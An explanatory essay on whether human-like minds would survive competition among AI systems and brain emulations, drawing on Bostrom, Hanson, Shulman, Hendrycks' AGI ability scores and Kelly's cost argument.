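The gains from using several copies may come partly from the extra computation. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several others. On an internal test, the system did 90 per cent better than a single agent. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web research, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed much of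 the gap.

This arrangement keeps only half of the fifth feature of human-like organisation. Each agent has many abilities bundled together, as a person does, but anyone with access to the model can copy it. It is therefore closer to an economy of identical generalists than to Bostrom's market in modules. However, companies may use it because general models were the first to work well. They could not have compared it with a well-developed market in specialised modules, because no such market exists.

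Agents also still outsource some work, often calling calculators, search engines and databases. These tools take few resources to call, and they work in standard formats that any model can learn. An agent that hands a long sum to a calculator is doing what Bostrom's uploads do when they rent arithmetic. Executive control is in constant use, and it has mostly stayed inside the general model, as the cost example would suggest.

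### Do machine abilities come in the human package?

Even a bundled machine need not have the same bundle as a person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities. They took the list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult on all of them.

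| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile no healthy person has. The scores are a year old and don't apply to GPT-5's successors. They also depend on the choice of tests and on weighting every ability equally, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. But they show that a machine can have some human abilities without others that accompany them in people, and still be useful to millions of people.

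The total may exaggerate how generally capable such a machine is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that in people an extreme weakness in one broad ability usually impairs the whole, and proposes a score that takes account of this. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses much more than a geometric mean does, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57 per cent, but its geometric mean is zero because it scored zero for storing memories. Which average is better depends on the job. A machine that translates unrelated letters loses little by forgetting each one afterwards, but a personal assistant needs to remember its employer from one day to the next.

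More recent work has produced better methods but no new profiles. Burnell and colleagues use hypothetical systems to distinguish one that beats the median person on all ten of their faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Their method would show whether newer models' abilities have become more even, but not which abilities a machine can do without, because that depends on the work people give it.

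Developers often make up for a weak ability with a strong one or with an outside tool. They put whole documents or programs into a model's working memory because the model cannot store them permanently, and attach a search engine because the model's recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a large working memory is an inefficient substitute for long-term storage and fails on tasks that take days or weeks, and that searching a database cannot replace learning from experience.

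The best argument for bundling memory with the abilities that use it is that a person who learns from a mistake can draw on that experience later without deciding to look it up, whereas an agent with an outside store has to know that the store contains something relevant. But an employer who needs a task done has no more reason to object to an effective workaround than to an accountant's use of a calculator. Even Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be an added module that adjusts a model's connections as the model gains experience. Such a module would need to fit its model closely, so memory may illustrate Bostrom's point about tailoring better than mathematics does.

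## Could human-like minds persist without being optimal?

Companies often keep an old computer system for decades after better ones go on sale, because so many other systems depend on it. If other systems come to depend on human-like minds, those minds might also persist after a better design appears, because switching would be expensive. Suppose switching would save 10 units a year but cost 150 units in new tools, new contracts and retraining. It would take 15 years to pay for itself, so an owner who needs the money back within ten years would keep the old design, while one who can wait twenty would replace it.

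### Human minds as software

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that people are too quick to assume that human-like minds will lose to other kinds of software. At present the software in a human mind can't leave the brain, and brains improve far more slowly than computers. If engineers could move that software to artificial hardware, for example by emulating a brain, this handicap would disappear and only the quality of the software would matter. Both human-like and ordinary software would benefit from past work. Programmers have spent decades fitting ordinary software to computers, and human minds suit the languages, firms, laws and governments that people have built.

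Critics say that software that isn't human-like could have fewer biases, a more reliable memory and a design that is easier to understand and change. Hanson replies that these objections to human-like software apply just as well to familiar software. His reply fits the objection about design, since large programs are also hard to understand and change. It fits the objection about memory less well, since an ordinary database already remembers more reliably than a person. An entirely new kind of software might have none of these faults, but it would start with less investment behind it and fewer other systems adapted to it.

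In August 2017 Hanson asked his Twitter followers which current kind of software most software in the distant future will resemble. He also asked which would win if software like that in our brains competed only with the kind people write now. In the two-way contest, only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly. Most who expected it to lose thought something entirely new would replace it. The polls were informal and his followers are not a representative sample, so we can't infer much from the numbers.

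The reason his followers gave is more useful. They believed that the range of possible software is huge and mostly unexplored, which is also why Bostrom doubts that human-like minds are optimal. But this belief counts against every existing kind of software. Hanson concludes that human-like software is at least as likely as any known competitor to have winning descendants. He and Bostrom could both be right, because descendants can be very different from their ancestors, as birds are from dinosaurs. The winning descendants of human minds might have few of the five features of human-like organisation.

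### Minds that other systems depend on

Hanson makes his fuller case for persistence in *A Tangled Task Future*. He calls a task "tangled" if it belongs to a dense network of tasks that people must coordinate carefully. Resolving a dispute between two departments, for example, is more tangled than repairing a pump. He argues that skull size limited how many mental tools evolution could give us, but evolution had a very long time to make them work together. Programmers have imitated many of these tools separately but haven't learned to combine them as well as evolution did.

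He therefore expects machines to take over the least tangled tasks first, such as monitoring, moving objects and repairing equipment, while human-like minds continue to make decisions, advise and resolve conflicts. The descendants of these minds might keep the brain's two most tangled networks. One manages attention, working memory and decisions, and the other is active when people recall memories and reflect on themselves. They might also keep recognisable forms of natural language and contract law.

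Language models don't fit this order well. They can already interpret documents, write and give advice, which Hanson counts as more tangled than average, while people still do most equipment repair. Language models also weaken his argument about institutions. A model that has learned from human writing can read contracts and emails meant for people, so a mind doesn't need human-like organisation to benefit from what people have built around language.

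Rapid growth would weaken the argument further. If an economy doubles every month, half of its capacity at any time is less than a month old, and the owners of that new capacity had no old minds to replace when they built it. They might still choose human-like minds to deal with existing customers and laws, but they would avoid much of the cost of switching.

### Would an emulated mind stay whole?

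*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", much like Bostrom's uploads. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so competition drives nearly all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Hanson expects ems to remain recognisably human, even though workers this poor might seem likely to shed every ability they don't need for their jobs, or to rent it from others.

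Hanson argues that engineers could learn to copy a brain long before they learned to redesign one. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that they would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the cells produce a mind when they work together. *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) compares the brain to old financial software whose logic is badly tangled and whose readable source code is lost. Even with dozens of such programs to study, a programmer would find it very hard to work out a general method for doing what they do.

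Hanson allows for perhaps a thousand useful adjustments. Engineers might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, and ems might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting, but he thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, namely those that support social life, embody shared standards, or are common to most mammals.

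A reader who commented on *Can Human-Like Software Win?* thought employers would go much further, because processing power would be scarce. An em on a help line would still recognise a caller's anger but would never take offence, and one that sorted satellite photographs might not need speech. Another reader replied that speech and higher thought are valuable to anyone who works in a group. This reader added that the cells in our bodies still use much of their single-celled ancestors' machinery.

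The two examples in the first comment have different implications for cognitive architecture. An em that never takes offence has lost an inclination, and its mind could still be organised like ours. Removing speech takes away a whole ability, and a market in workers without it would be closer to Bostrom's market in modules. But even speech might be difficult to remove if the parts of the brain that produce it also do other work.

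The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), argues that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another will inevitably remove everything that doesn't increase output. Hanson's comparison with old software is a good reason to expect this to happen slowly, but not to rule it out. Engineers could edit a mind without understanding it by making a million copies, changing each one at random and keeping those that still worked. Cave fish lost their eyes through a similar process.

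Hanson's forecast also covers a much shorter period than Bostrom's question. Hanson extrapolates from past eras to guess, very roughly, that the em era will last a year or two. A typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, so this would feel like one or two thousand years to the ems. They could do a great deal of neuroscience. Human-like minds might therefore stay whole throughout the era he describes and still disappear later.

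### Groups of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Because its members would accept deletion, which self-interested emulations would try to avoid, such a group could save a worker's state when it is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. For example, if a worker averages 40 per cent of peak output over a day, using only fresh copies would multiply output by 2.5.

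The members could also trust one another, because the group could test one emulation's loyalty exhaustively, copy it, and delete each copy before its values had time to change. Shulman thinks that even a modest productivity advantage would let such groups dominate an unregulated market, because wages would barely cover the cost of hardware. They might also win wars, because a group of copies could treat the death of 90 per cent of its population as routine deletion and replace its losses, while the same losses would be a disaster for individuals who cared about their own survival.

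At first, the members of these groups could have complete human minds. Human-like organisation would then survive, but only in the members, since the group as a whole would be very unlike a person. The groups would also be good at changing their members, because they could test new teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies and delete the failures. Shulman warns that competition could force groups to adopt changes that raised output but risked insanity or a change of values.

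In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that ems could get most of these benefits from property rights, contracts and trade. An em could agree before being copied that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Sharing values also has drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be unable to merge what they have learned, and a group that keeps returning to one saved state loses those adaptations. He notes that teams and firms share values more successfully than nations do, and expects groups of ems to be somewhat larger than today's organisations but not to take over the world.

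Hanson's objection is strongest for work that requires long experience and weakest for short, repetitive jobs. Even in his scenario, most ems are copies that end after a brief task. He and Shulman therefore disagree more about whether a typical copy needs to be devoted to a group than about how long it will last.

### What would it cost to run a human mind on a machine?

These arguments all assume that machines can run human minds cheaply. Kevin Kelly denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. In theory, any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can if it has unlimited time and memory, but real minds have limited time to respond. Kelly infers that very human-like thought requires very human-like tissue, and that growing such tissue would cost more than having a baby.

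His inference goes too far, because different materials can do the same job in time if both are fast enough. The comparison with a baby also leaves out the roughly twenty years of upbringing that each new person needs and a copied emulation does not. But he may well be right about the cost. Suppose simulating a human-scale cortex in real time took 7 gigawatts, about what *AHaH Computing* extrapolated from IBM's simulation. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1.4 million an hour, about 28,000 times the pay of someone who earns $50 an hour. But Hanson expects future hardware that recovers most of the energy it uses to run an emulation on much less energy than a brain needs.

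Which technology arrives first also matters. In Hanson's scenario, other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations appear, which gives emulations time to become established. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson guessed that emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human-level intelligence first. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether emulations would arrive before human-level AI built from scratch. The 71 forecasters who answered gave Hanson only a 3 per cent chance of winning. If he loses, other machines will have the advantage of being established, because companies will have adapted their tools and habits to them before emulations arrive.

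### An economy with nobody in it

Bostrom worries that the most competitive machines could replace us and have no experiences, leaving nobody to benefit from the wealth they create. If consciousness is not the most efficient way to do the work, an economy could contain structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today and still have no conscious inhabitants. He calls this an "uninhabited society", and in *Superintelligence* he compares it to a Disneyland with no children. He doesn't predict this outcome, nor does he object to minds made of silicon.

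The outcome will occur only if a better design than ours exists, competition is strong enough to eliminate inefficient minds, nobody succeeds in restraining that competition, and the successors lack consciousness.

Bostrom distinguishes between competition that eliminates a kind of mind and competition that only reduces its share. Suppose conscious minds and their competitors start out equal in number, and conscious minds increase by 2 per cent a year while the others increase by 10 per cent. After a century there are seven times as many conscious minds as at the start, but they make up only about 0.05 per cent of the total. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that conscious minds could keep their property for ever against far more powerful competitors.

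Play and even consciousness might survive if future minds had to advertise their quality. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens treat it as evidence of fitness, and people may have evolved to joke, dance and write poetry for similar reasons. Bostrom is sceptical because much display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly instead of relying on such displays.

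If competition threatened conscious minds, people could change its rules. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds whose lives are worth living. A single country that did this would fall behind its competitors, so he thinks the policy would require a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power. He admits a singleton could also become a permanent tyranny. Shulman thinks groups of copied minds could make a singleton easier to create, because rival powers could each supply loyal copies to joint inspection teams and reset them regularly so that they couldn't pass on secrets.

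The assumption about consciousness is the least secure of the three, because nobody knows which kinds of organisation produce it. If global workspace theory is right, a mind could differ from ours in most respects and still be conscious, as long as it had a suitable workspace. Even if the individual modules were unconscious, the world might still contain minds. Alexander speculates in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* that patterns of activity across a whole economy might reproduce, evolve and eventually become intelligent, though he admits he should have written this part as science fiction.

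Human-like organisation doesn't guarantee a good life. In Bostrom's second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, conscious workers do nothing but drudgery. The ems in *The Age of Em* come close to this, since they work most of the time for little more than the cost of their hardware. Hanson thinks most would still find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, he asks critics to consider the em era from its residents' point of view before disowning them, and says he can't confidently call those who still do so wrong. His advice assumes that there will be residents with a point of view, which is reasonable for whole emulations but doesn't address Bostrom's worry about the minds that might replace them.
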